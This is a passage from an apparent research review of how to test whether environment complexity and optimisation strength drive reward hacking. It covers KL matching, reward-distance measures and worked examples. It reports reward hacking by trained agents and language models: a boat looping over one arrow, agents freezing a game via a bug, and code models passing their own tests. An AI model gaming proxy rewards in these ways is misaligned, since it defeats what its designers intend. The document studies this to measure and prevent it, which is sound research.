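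*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, for policies which reweight outputs by rank, the KL divergence does not depend on the distribution of prompts. If outputs practically never tie or repeat, as its formula for the divergence assumes, the same *n* gives the same KL divergence in every environment. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between the formula and the true value is unbounded, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely at the start, its KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is, but the formula gives 1.84 at *n* = 16. With a thousand equally likely outputs, the formula would be almost exact. Small environments offer fewer distinct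 outputs, so the formula overstates optimisation strength most in the simple cells of the experiment.

A KL penalty limits the same distance during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) writes the penalised reward for answer *a* to question *q* as

*R*(*q*, *a*) − β ln[π(*a*|*q*)/π₀(*a*|*q*)],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation while the number of steps stays the same. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues the penalty acted like early stopping. The true reward depended only on the KL divergence that the model reached, whatever the penalty, though they warn that this may be sensitive to other training settings. For a comparison between environments the bigger worry is the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so if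 the complex environment simply offers larger rewards, the same β restrains the agent less there.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set optimisation strength with a single regularisation parameter, α, in environments small enough for an algorithm to compute policies without trial and error. A larger α makes the policy more random, and they define optimisation pressure as λ = e^−α, which runs from near 0 (almost random) to near 1 (almost optimal). They applied α in two ways. In the maximum causal entropy method, the agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. A Boltzmann policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the best expected return available after that action.

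This control leaves less to chance than the others, since exploration, luck and learning rates play no part, but its settings still don't carry over between environments. In a state where one action is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, with α set to 1 (so λ is about 0.37), a Boltzmann policy picks the good action 73 percent of the time when there are two actions, but only 23 percent of the time when there are ten. The optimisation pressure is identical by definition, yet the agent in the richer environment does much worse by its own reward.

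If optimisation strength means how hard training pushes, model size is the control furthest from it. A larger model usually starts with more skill, and it may be better at both the intended solution and the exploit. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model's true reward started higher and rose less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and true rewards was also almost the same for both models, so size hardly changed how much they overoptimised in that setting.

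### An early study that combined the two factors

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found a much stronger effect of network size. It tested nine proxies across four simulated environments: cars on a highway, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. Some proxies gave the designer's goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one measured a goal in only part of the environment. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Larger networks earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies, and the drop was abrupt under four of those.

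One abrupt fall in true reward occurred on a highway where cars join from a ramp. The true reward depended on commute time, while the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled, which slowed traffic slightly, but larger networks kept it from merging. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway kept their speed, even though the car on the ramp stayed stopped.

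Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the effective search space of policies available to the agent, which depends on model size, training steps, action space and observation space. An agent also interacts with its environment through actions and observations, so this definition merges the two factors that a factorial experiment has to separate. This was reasonable for testing whether more capable agents hack more, but it means that not all their results are evidence about stronger optimisation.

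In the highway environment, for example, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen number and then made the rounding finer, with the network size fixed. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. If stronger optimisation means pushing the proxy higher, there was no sign of it here. Finer rounding gave the agent more actions to choose from, so this looks more like evidence about environment complexity, though it comes from one environment and one proxy. In the COVID environment, they gave the agent better observations by raising a simulator setting, the share of the population tested. The proxy reward was again similar and the true reward slightly lower.

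They varied training steps only in Riverraid, using a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly. True reward rose and then fell as training went on. Yet their summary of the nine proxies records no fall for a Riverraid proxy of this type, apparently because the summary is based on network size. So whether more optimisation lowers true reward can depend on whether the experimenter increases training steps or network size.

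Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and earned more true reward, so the summary records no fall in true reward here either. But some agents had found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. A count of hacked runs would have included these agents, but the trend in average true reward does not show them.

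### Language models under one training recipe and under many

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the puzzles, using the same training settings for every puzzle and model size. The models learned from an observed reward, the proxy, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. The two rewards were identical in two of the four puzzles. Before training, all the models scored close to the minimum and did not show the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared after training.

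In the Boat Race puzzle, a boat is meant to complete laps of a small track, and it earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters went back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward settled at about 22, with a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the puzzle and scored about 24 observed and 48 hidden. If those figures are comparable, the exploit earned slightly less than the intended solution even in observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to too little exploration, since the models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap. A more thorough search for observed reward might therefore have led to less hacking, contrary to the usual claim about strength.

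The effect of model size is hard to isolate. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut reduces reward only when a supervisor is watching, the 7-billion model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden in two of its three runs, and the 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both measures, and the gap between observed and hidden stayed at 15 on these rounded figures. But because of the cost of computing, the 14-billion runs on these two puzzles stopped before they had fully converged, so the models differed in how completely they were trained as well as in size.

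Çağatan and Zhao also added an entropy bonus, a practical method related to Karwowski's α. A coefficient of 0.01 did not remove the exploits, and one of 0.1 made the models incoherent. Optimisation strength can be varied smoothly in an exactly solved environment, but this may be hard to reproduce with a language model. The four puzzles cannot serve as levels of complexity because they differ in their rules, hazards and how they give reward.

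Conversely, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, kept the type of task fixed and varied the training recipe, in 325 runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models wrote solutions to programming problems in environments with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, a solution earned full reward if it passed either the real tests or a test function that the model had written itself. Deng and colleagues recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions were hacks.

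In runs starting from the same model, the onset of hacking moved when the number of solutions sampled per problem, the learning rate, or the order of the problems changed. Sampling more solutions per problem could make hacking start at an earlier step. That makes sense if hacks are rare at first, because a larger sample is more likely to include one for training to reinforce. However, each step used 16 problems, so going from 16 to 64 solutions per problem raised the total from 256 to 1,024 samples per step. A run that began hacking in half as many steps would still have used twice as many samples by then, so more sampling could delay hacking when onset is measured in samples instead of steps.

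The order of the problems also had a large effect. Deng and colleagues used a simulator they had built of the training process to choose four promising orderings, then trained real models with them. These orderings delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four baseline orderings of the same problems. Ordering is separate from both optimisation strength and environment complexity, but if it varied between the cells of an experiment, researchers could easily mistake its effect for that of either factor. Matching runs by their starting hack rates is also unreliable, because a model that hacked more before training sometimes took substantially longer to reach the onset.

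These comparisons mostly concern one factor. Deng and colleagues also used a second loophole, in which a model could hard-code the answers to visible examples, but they changed the prompt and the definition of a hack along with it. The two versions don't differ in complexity in any way that an experimenter could measure.

### Controls for environment complexity

Karwowski and colleagues used more separate controls for the environment than the other studies above. They used square grids from 2 by 2 to 14 by 14, random environments with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions, and branching trees from 2 to 9 levels deep. Adding states to a grid also makes the agent plan further ahead, because the shortest route between opposite corners grows from 2 moves in the smallest grid to 26 in the largest. In their random environments, any action can lead to any state, so adding states doesn't lengthen routes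 in the same way.

Counting actions has a different weakness, because it ignores how much each action changes what the agent can do. Finer control of an accelerator can add a thousand actions that are nearly identical to the old ones. A reverse gear adds only one, but it might let a car cross the same checkpoint repeatedly. The accelerator adds far more complexity by this count, even though the reverse gear is more likely to add an exploit. Counting objects has the same weakness, since they matter mostly through what the agent can do with them. An experimenter should decide before training whether to count actions and objects or the interactions between them, and stick to that choice.

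One of Pan and colleagues' traffic environments has 10 to 20 cars that follow a fixed model of human driving and 1 to 4 cars that learn. Adding either type of car makes the environment more complex, but adding a car that learns also adds another optimiser, so both factors increase at once. In a factorial experiment, the added agents should therefore follow fixed rules, unless the experiment is about how learners interact.

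Lengthening the episode (the horizon) can create an exploit without adding any objects. Suppose a repeatable trick earns 1 point every two steps, while the intended goal earns 40 points once and ends the episode. In 50 steps the trick earns 25 points, less than the goal, but in 500 steps it earns 250. A longer horizon is a legitimate way to enlarge an environment, but it also changes the quality of the reward, because it changes how well the proxy ranks the agent's options.

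Tools are probably the most relevant variable to adjust for language-model agents. Wang and Huang quote Junyang Lin, who formerly led the Qwen team, as saying that better tools "enlarge the attack surface for spurious optimization". They propose giving one model more and more tools and testing whether quality falls in the aspects of its work that nobody evaluates.

Wang and Huang leave open some decisions needed to run the test. Suppose the agent writes market reports and its evaluation checks only whether the final figures are right. The unevaluated dimensions might include whether it cites its data correctly and whether it leaves other people's files alone. An experimenter could offer 5, 10 or 20 tools and score these two dimensions each time. The dimensions have to stay the same because each new tool brings new ways to go wrong. If the experimenter added those to the score, quality could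 seem to fall just because the list of scored dimensions had changed.

This version also has only one level of optimisation strength. A simple way to add the second factor is to sample *n* reports for each tool set and select the one with the best evaluated score, with *n* set to 1, 4, 16 and 64. Wang and Huang predict more than a general decline in quality, because their model ties the distortion to the influence of the evaluation. If adding tools lowered quality equally at every *n*, the tools might just be confusing the model writing the reports.

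Several existing testbeds let experimenters vary features of the environment separately. MDP Playground generates small artificial environments with settings for the numbers of states and actions, the delay before a reward, and randomness. MiniHack, based on the dungeon game NetHack, lets experimenters place individual objects, monsters and traps. Its ready-made room tasks come in two sizes, each with versions that add monsters or traps, so they are already close to a full factorial grid. Procgen, the collection of generated games that includes CoinRun, can vary the number of training levels, but its easy and hard modes differ in several features at once. TextWorld generates text adventure games with separate settings for the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest.

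None of these comes with a proxy and a true reward that differ in a controlled way, so the experimenter has to write both. An equivalent for tool-using agents would need tools that can be added one at a time and a record of everything the agent did with them. The text gridworlds have hidden rewards but fixed layouts, so they are more useful as a source of exploits than for varying complexity.

### Neutral additions

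Adding an object to an environment always gives the agent one more thing to look at and try, and it may also open a new route to the proxy reward. The extra object can slow training or make the model more error-prone even if it is useless. A neutral addition opens no such route, so it only gives the agent more to look at and try.

The cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses could be tested in three versions of a building. One has a few bare rooms. Another has the same rooms plus ten pictures on the walls, which the robot can look at and touch but which have nothing to do with bleach. The third has ten sinks instead of the pictures, and the robot can pour bleach down any of them. The difference in results between the bare building and the one with pictures estimates the effect of size alone. The difference between the buildings with pictures and sinks estimates the effect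 of the new exploits, provided the two additions are equally distracting.

In the search model, the pictures only dilute the exploits, so they should lower the hack rate under weak optimisation and make almost no difference under very strong optimisation. If pictures raised the hack rate as much as sinks did, that would be evidence against the explanation that complex environments contain more exploits.

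MDP Playground can add a part of the state that follows its own rules and never affects the reward, which is about as neutral as an addition can be. Neutrality is harder to guarantee in richer settings, because an object is neutral only relative to a particular proxy. The Tomato Watering gridworld contains a bucket that makes every tomato appear watered to the agent, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for scenery. The animated water in Pokemon Red was harmless until someone rewarded an agent for seeing new screens.

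In a small environment, the experimenter can check whether an addition is neutral by computing the best achievable proxy reward with and without it. If the best score rises, the addition isn't neutral. An unchanged best score doesn't prove neutrality, since a new exploit may equal an old score or fall just short of it, as the one in Boat Race seems to. A fuller check is to list the policies that score well and look for any that depend on the new object. Where that isn't possible, the experimenter could train a separate agent much harder than any in the main experiment and inspect what it does with the supposedly neutral objects, though finding no exploit this way wouldn't prove that none exists.

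A neutral addition may also get in the way. A picture on the wall blocks nothing, but a statue in the corridor could block the route to the sink and reduce hacking for a reason unrelated to size. Even an addition that blocks nothing may make the intended solution harder to find. This would change the task's difficulty, which needs its own control.

### Giving two environments the same optimisation

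Training for the same number of steps does not give equal optimisation in two environments. In 100,000 actions, an agent completes 2,000 episodes if each lasts 50 actions, but only 200 if each lasts 500. Even if episodes are equally long, the agent tries each state-action pair an average of 1,000 times in an environment with 100 pairs, but only 10 times in one with 10,000. The agent in the larger environment may be barely trained when the agent in the smaller one has nearly finished learning.

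The invented results below show how much this can matter. For each environment, the table gives the agent's proxy reward as a share of the best achievable, followed by its hack rate.

| Training steps | Simple: proxy reached | Simple: hack rate | Complex: proxy reached | Complex: hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 12% | 90% | 30% |

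Suppose an experimenter defines weak optimisation as 1,000 steps and strong as 4,000. From weak to strong, the hack rate rises by 6 points in the simple environment and 5 in the complex one, so the interaction is −1 point. If weak instead means reaching 60 percent of the achievable proxy reward and strong means reaching 90 percent, the same training runs give rises of 6 and 24 points, and the interaction is +18 points. The results differ because the first definition compares the environments at equal numbers of steps, while the second compares them at equal fractions of the achievable proxy reward.

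Matching on compute tests whether training in a richer environment with the same amount of compute leads to more hacking, which is often what a laboratory wants to know. The laboratory still has to decide what to count, because a long list of tools makes a language model use more compute per step, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal compute. Matching on compute cannot distinguish an environment that discourages hacking from one in which the agent hasn't learned much yet.

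Matching on KL divergence asks whether hacking differs when training has moved the policy equally far from where it started. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give this some theoretical backing. They model the true rewards of possible responses as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a starting policy that ignores those rewards. With a KL budget of *K*, the average gain in true reward is then at most σ√(2*K*). A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of up to 2σ, and 8 nats allows up to 4σ. In environments that fit the model, the same KL budget therefore sets the same ceiling on improvement, measured in standard deviations. (The amount of data used to learn the proxy sets a separate ceiling, which no increase in *K* can lift.)

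The highest hack rate that a given KL budget allows depends on how common the exploit is at the start. If the starting policy uses an exploit with probability *q*, then a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/*q*), which is 4.6 nats when *q* is 1 in 100 and 6.9 nats when it is 1 in 1,000. If neutral additions to a small environment lowered *q* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a budget of 4.6 nats could produce a hack rate of 100 percent in the small environment but at most about 75 percent in the enlarged one. Matching on KL divergence therefore does not remove the effect of dilution from the comparison.

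Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, because a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. The same problem could arise when comparing environments, especially if one leaves more room for changes that don't affect the reward. KL also accumulates over an episode, so a policy that moves by 0.01 nats per action accumulates 0.5 nats over 50 actions and 5 nats over 500. The experimenter therefore has to choose whether to match KL per action or per episode.

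A third comparison matches agents on the fraction of achievable proxy reward they earn, to test whether equally successful agents rely more on exploits in the complex environment. Karwowski and colleagues rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, which is possible because they can compute both. In other studies, the maximum may be a guess. Çağatan and Zhao list a rough maximum of 50 for observed reward in Boat Race, but the model that completed laps scored about 24. The exploit earns 22 points, which is 44 percent of the listed maximum but 92 percent of that model's score.

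A deeper problem arises when an exploit sets the maximum reward. If the best intended solution earns 100 points and an exploit in the complex environment earns 200, an agent has to use the exploit to average 90 percent of the maximum. Matching agents at that percentage therefore guarantees hacking in the complex environment, however the agents are trained. It is better to measure performance against the proxy reward of the best intended solution, so that 90 percent means 90 points in both environments and agents can reach it without an exploit.

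Even then, the experimenter is choosing checkpoints by a score that hacking affects. An agent that finds an exploit may jump from 50 points to 200 between two checkpoints, leaving no checkpoint near 90. Another may reach 90 only because it has started to hack. Plotting hack rate against proxy reward over each whole run avoids picking a single checkpoint and shows such jumps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* looked much more alike when they plotted true reward against proxy reward than against KL divergence, although the curves still differed.

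## Keeping the quality of the reward fixed when the environment changes

A comparison between two environments isolates the effect of complexity only if the proxy reward is equally good in both, however the experimenter matches optimisation strength. Keeping the same reward code does not guarantee this. Adding a study room to the cleaning robot's house made an unchanged proxy worse, and adding a single object can do the same.

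### A vase on the shortest path

Suppose an office robot earns proxy reward for deliveries, and slightly less for slow ones. It has four policies, and at first the proxy and the true reward match for all of them. Then someone puts a vase on the shortest path, and breaking it lowers the true reward by 1 point. The robot breaks the vase if it takes the shortest path or wanders around the office.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward without the vase | True reward with the vase |
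|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the shortest path | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliver by a detour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wander around | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Nobody has edited the reward, so one proxy column covers both offices. Without the vase, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 1. With it, counting each policy once, the mean proxy reward is 0.475 and the mean true reward is −0.025. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 0.8575, and the squared deviations to 0.9075 and 1.8075, so the correlation is

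0.8575 / √(0.9075 × 1.8075) ≈ 0.67.

The policy with the best proxy score now earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. A researcher who optimised hard in both offices could correctly attribute this drop to either complexity or a worse reward.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case called Lavaland. A designer imagines a world without lava and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while preferring dirt to grass. When the robot meets lava in a new world, it drives through it. Her tests in the lava-free world could not have caught the omission, because a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there.

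Simplifying an environment can also lower the quality of a reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. When A is reachable, the agent goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

### What an experimenter could hold fixed

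The reward's code is the easiest thing to hold fixed, and other researchers can check that it has not changed. But the same code can behave unpredictably on new objects. In one version of the lava example, the reward relies on a terrain classifier that was never trained on lava, so its output on lava is meaningless and the reward is arbitrary. The vase, by contrast, predictably has no effect on the proxy.

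Another option is to fix the effort that goes into writing and testing the reward, and let the designer revise it for each environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a model that could make this more precise, although they built it to infer what a designer wants. It gives the probability that a designer writes a particular proxy as

*P*(proxy) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces),

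where the expectation refers to the environment the designer has in mind and β measures how close to optimal she is as a designer. Suppose she chooses between a proxy with a vase penalty, which leads to the detour and a true reward of 0.9, and one without it, which leads to 0. With β = 2, she includes the penalty with odds of e^1.8 to 1, or about 86 percent of the time. With ten vases on ten separate delivery routes, and rewards that add up across routes, the chance that she remembers every one is 0.86 to the tenth power, about 22 percent. The designer is as careful as before, but she now usually misses something.

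Keeping β fixed means she considers each vase equally carefully, which takes about ten times as long. A designer with a fixed number of hours would presumably do worse. The quality of the reward also depends on the design method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reports that designing rewards separately for several environments, then combining them, reduces the burden on designers and improves performance. An experimenter who fixes design effort should therefore fix the procedure as well as the hours.

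The remaining options measure the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

**Correlation under a reference policy.** *Correlated Proxies* uses the correlation

*r* = E[(*R̃* − mean of *R̃*)(*R* − mean of *R*)] / (σ̃σ),

where *R̃* is the proxy, *R* is the true reward, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. All of these are computed over the states and actions that a base policy visits. If each of the office robot's four policies counts as a single action, and the base policy picks among them at random, *r* is the 0.67 calculated above. If the base policy instead alternates between the detour and standing still, *r* is 1, because it never breaks the vase. If it takes the shortest path 2 percent of the time and splits the rest equally between those two, *r* is about 0.95. The office and the code are the same in all three cases.

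The choice of base policy also affects what counts as hacking, because *Correlated Proxies* sets the threshold at the base policy's own true reward. The random base policy averages −0.025, so the shortest path, which earns 0, is not hacking. The base policy that takes the shortest path 2 percent of the time averages about 0.44, so the shortest path then counts as hacking.

Even when the correlation is equal in two environments, it may protect against hacking in only one of them. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

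true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)],

with both gains measured over the base policy and in its standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the ratio of new to old visit frequency, minus 1. Take *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2. If χ² is 9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the bound allows it to fall by 1.25. The same correlation can therefore guarantee less in a larger environment, where an agent has more room to leave the base policy's usual states.

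The experiments in the paper show that training on a proxy can reduce the true reward even when the two are positively correlated. They covered traffic control, a pandemic, insulin doses, language-model training and a tomato-watering gridworld. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it without regularisation pushed true reward below the base policy's. In the gridworld, for example, true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

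**EPIC distance.** Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions without training an agent. Their measure first removes potential shaping, which is any bonus of the form γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Here γ is the discount on future reward and Φ is any function of the state. Such bonuses cancel along a path and leave the best policy unchanged. To remove them, EPIC replaces *R* with

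*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. If ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a chosen "coverage" distribution of transitions, the distance is

*D* = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 to 1. In the vase example, with each policy again counted as one action, it rises from 0 to about 0.41.

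The formula does not use the environment's dynamics, the rules for which state follows which action, so EPIC can compare rewards on transitions that are impossible in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues see this as an advantage because such transitions may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that using impossible transitions means evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

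Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the proxy perfectly. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a factor *K*, which reflects how well the coverage distribution represents what optimal agents do. With uniform coverage, *K* can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With four actions, that maximum is 400 for 10 states and 40,000 for 100 states, so at the same EPIC distance the guarantee can be up to a hundred times weaker in the larger environment.

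**STARC and the projected angle.** Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do take the dynamics into account:

*d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = *m*(*s*(*R*₁), *s*(*R*₂)), where *s*(*R*) = *c*(*R*)/*n*(*c*(*R*)).

The function *c* removes every difference that cannot affect how the reward ranks policies, apart from scale. Dividing by the norm *n* removes scale, and *m* measures the distance between the results. (If *c*(*R*) is zero everywhere, the division is skipped.) One choice of *c*, for any fixed policy π, is

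*c*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S*′)],

where *V* is the expected future reward under π, and the next state *S*′ follows the environment's own dynamics. An experimenter can estimate this by sampling from the environment.

The projected angle that Karwowski and colleagues use belongs to the same family. It treats rewards as directions in the space of action frequencies, with later steps counting less. The projection *M* removes the part of a reward that no change of policy could affect. The angle between rewards *R*₀ and *R*₁ is then

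θ = arccos[(*MR*₀ · *MR*₁) / (‖*MR*₀‖ ‖*MR*₁‖)].

The angle θ is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the vase example, cos θ equals the correlation, 0.67, so θ is about 48 degrees.

Changing the dynamics can change the angle between two rewards. Suppose the vase is in a locked side room that the robot cannot enter. Both rewards rank every available policy the same way, so the angle is zero. Unlocking the room makes the angle positive, because some policies now break the vase. The EPIC distance does not change if the experimenter keeps the same coverage distribution. But a delivery robot has no reason to enter the room, so in this case the larger angle would be a false alarm.

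Every STARC distance has constants *U* and *L* that bound the worst-case loss of true reward, as a share of the available range, from above and below. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. But their results are for a fixed environment and do not show that *U* and *L* are the same in a gridworld with 4 squares as in one with 196, so equal distances in two environments do not necessarily mean equal risks.

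Skalse and colleagues also tested how well the distances track losses, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Using a different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The environments were all the same size, so these tests don't show whether a given distance means the same thing in a larger one.

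| Held fixed | Depends on the dynamics? | Depends on a chosen distribution or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | No | No |
| Design effort | Only through the designer's tests | Only through the designer's tests |
| Correlation under a base policy | Yes, through the states the policy reaches | Yes, strongly |
| EPIC distance | No, unless the coverage comes from running a policy | Yes, the coverage distribution |
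| STARC distance | Yes | In some versions |
| Projected angle | Yes | No |

With language models, researchers often measure a reward model's accuracy instead, which is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that accuracy alone can be insufficient to predict overoptimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy values, there are two reward models with those accuracies where the first raises true reward much more slowly than the second. The first is slower because its scores vary less across the starting policy's outputs. The two values can be equal, so policies in two cells of an experiment could learn at different rates even if their reward models were equally accurate.

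### Fixing the gap removes part of the effect

Complexity could raise the hack rate by widening the gap between proxy and true reward, as the vase does. It could also raise the rate without changing the measured gap, for example by placing an existing exploit closer to where the agent starts. If the experimenter holds the code or the design effort constant, both mechanisms can operate and she estimates the total effect of complexity. If she holds the gap constant, she blocks the first mechanism and estimates only the remaining effect.

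The example below uses invented hack rates and measures the gap as a projected angle. Suppose the same reward code gives an angle of 20 degrees in the simple environment and 40 degrees in the complex one.

| | Simple, weak optimisation | Simple, strong optimisation | Complex, weak optimisation | Complex, strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 20° | 4% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| Gap of 40° | 7% | 30% | 9% | 45% |

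If the experimenter keeps the proxy's code fixed, its gap is 20 degrees in the simple environment and 40 in the complex one. Strengthening the optimisation then adds 6 points in the simple environment and 36 in the complex one, so the interaction is 30 points. If she rewrites the complex environment's proxy to reduce its gap to 20 degrees, strengthening adds 13 points there and the interaction is only 7. If she matches both environments at 40 degrees, the interaction is 13. All three figures are correct answers to different questions.

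The complexity argument is mainly about the total effect. Russell's point about neglected variables corresponds to fixed code. Amodei and colleagues' software analogy and Krakovna and colleagues' concern about false assumptions are closer to fixed design effort, since an equally careful designer makes more mistakes as complexity increases. None of these researchers assumes that the reward stays equally good. In Wang and Huang's model, complexity should have no remaining effect once the quality of the reward is fixed.

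An experiment that holds reward quality constant tests the narrower and stronger claim that complexity makes strong optimisation more dangerous even when the reward is just as good. A null result would suggest that a laboratory moving to a richer environment could keep hacking down by improving the reward, which is useful to know if improving the reward is feasible. It would not refute the usual argument. A positive total effect would not show whether better rewards are enough to keep hacking down.

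Estimating both effects requires only one extra condition at each level of optimisation strength. The experimenter runs the simple environment with its original proxy, the complex environment with the same proxy code, and the complex environment with a proxy rewritten to match the original gap. With two levels of strength, that makes six cells instead of four.

The remaining effect also depends on which measure of the gap the experimenter holds fixed. Suppose she defines reward quality as the true reward of the policy with the best proxy score. Under perfect optimisation, that is also the outcome she wants to compare, so matching it would make the environments agree by construction in the cells with the strongest optimisation. The experiment could then only find a difference under weaker optimisation. A measure that predicts harm less well leaves more variation to attribute to complexity,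 but some of that variation is just error in the measure. Anyone reporting a remaining effect should therefore say what they held constant, such as the projected angle or the correlation under a random policy.

### Matching rewards in practice

The most direct procedure is to set a target distance and choose a proxy in each environment that meets it. There is a loose precedent in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which adds a term based on EPIC and a target distance to its training loss, though for a different purpose. Karwowski and colleagues have a convenient way to make proxies with a range of distances. They draw two random rewards, treat *R*₀ as the true one, and mix them:

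*R*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*R*₀ + *tR*₁.

Setting *t* to the same value in every environment does not equalise the angles. If the two rewards have equal length after projection and are φ degrees apart, the mixed proxy's angle from the true reward satisfies

tan θ = *t* sin φ / (1 − *t* + *t* cos φ).

To get a proxy at 30 degrees, *t* must be about 0.37 if the two rewards being mixed are at right angles, but 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart. Random rewards are nearly at right angles in large environments but often not in small ones, so the experimenter has to solve for *t* each time. Mixed proxies also tend to be slightly wrong almost everywhere, whereas the delivery robot's reward is correct except where it concerns the vase. Results from them may therefore not carry over to rewards that people write.

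With a handwritten reward, the experimenter can adjust a penalty instead. Suppose the delivery robot loses *p* points of proxy reward for breaking the vase. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the correlation across the four policies rises smoothly from 0.67 to 1. But the policy with the highest proxy reward switches at *p* = 0.1, where the correlation is only about 0.74. A perfect optimiser takes the shortest path and earns a true reward of 0 when *p* is just below 0.1, but takes the detour and earns 0.9 when *p* is just above it. Two environments whose correlations match to within 0.05 could therefore fall on opposite sides of the switch, so the experimenter should check whether the best policy changes within her tolerance.

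Exact matching has a similar problem, because an average distance does not show where the errors are. Suppose that in the office without the vase, we replace the robot's option of standing still with watering a dry plant, which earns 0.84 points of true reward and no proxy reward. The four true rewards are then 1, 0.9, 0.84 and 0, and their correlation with the proxy is again about 0.67. The vase office and the plant office have the same angle and, with uniform coverage, the same EPIC distance. But the policy with the best proxy score earns 1 point of true reward in the plant office, the most available, and 0 in the vase office.

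Matching the worst-case loss in STARC's sense would not fix this. That loss is the largest drop in true reward from any switch between policies that doesn't lower the proxy reward. In the plant office, the worst switch is from watering the plant to wandering around, which loses 84 percent of the true reward's range. In the vase office, it is from standing still to wandering around, which loses about 53 percent. By this measure the plant office is more dangerous, although an agent trained hard on deliveries there would end up neither watering the plant nor wandering around.

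A theorem by Karwowski and colleagues helps to explain why an angle says so little about the outcome. Let *J* be the expected proxy reward of a policy and η its list of action frequencies. If the proxy prefers policy B to policy A, some true reward within θ of the proxy prefers A exactly when

(*J*(B) − *J*(A)) / ‖η(B) − η(A)‖ < sin θ × ‖*MR*₁‖,

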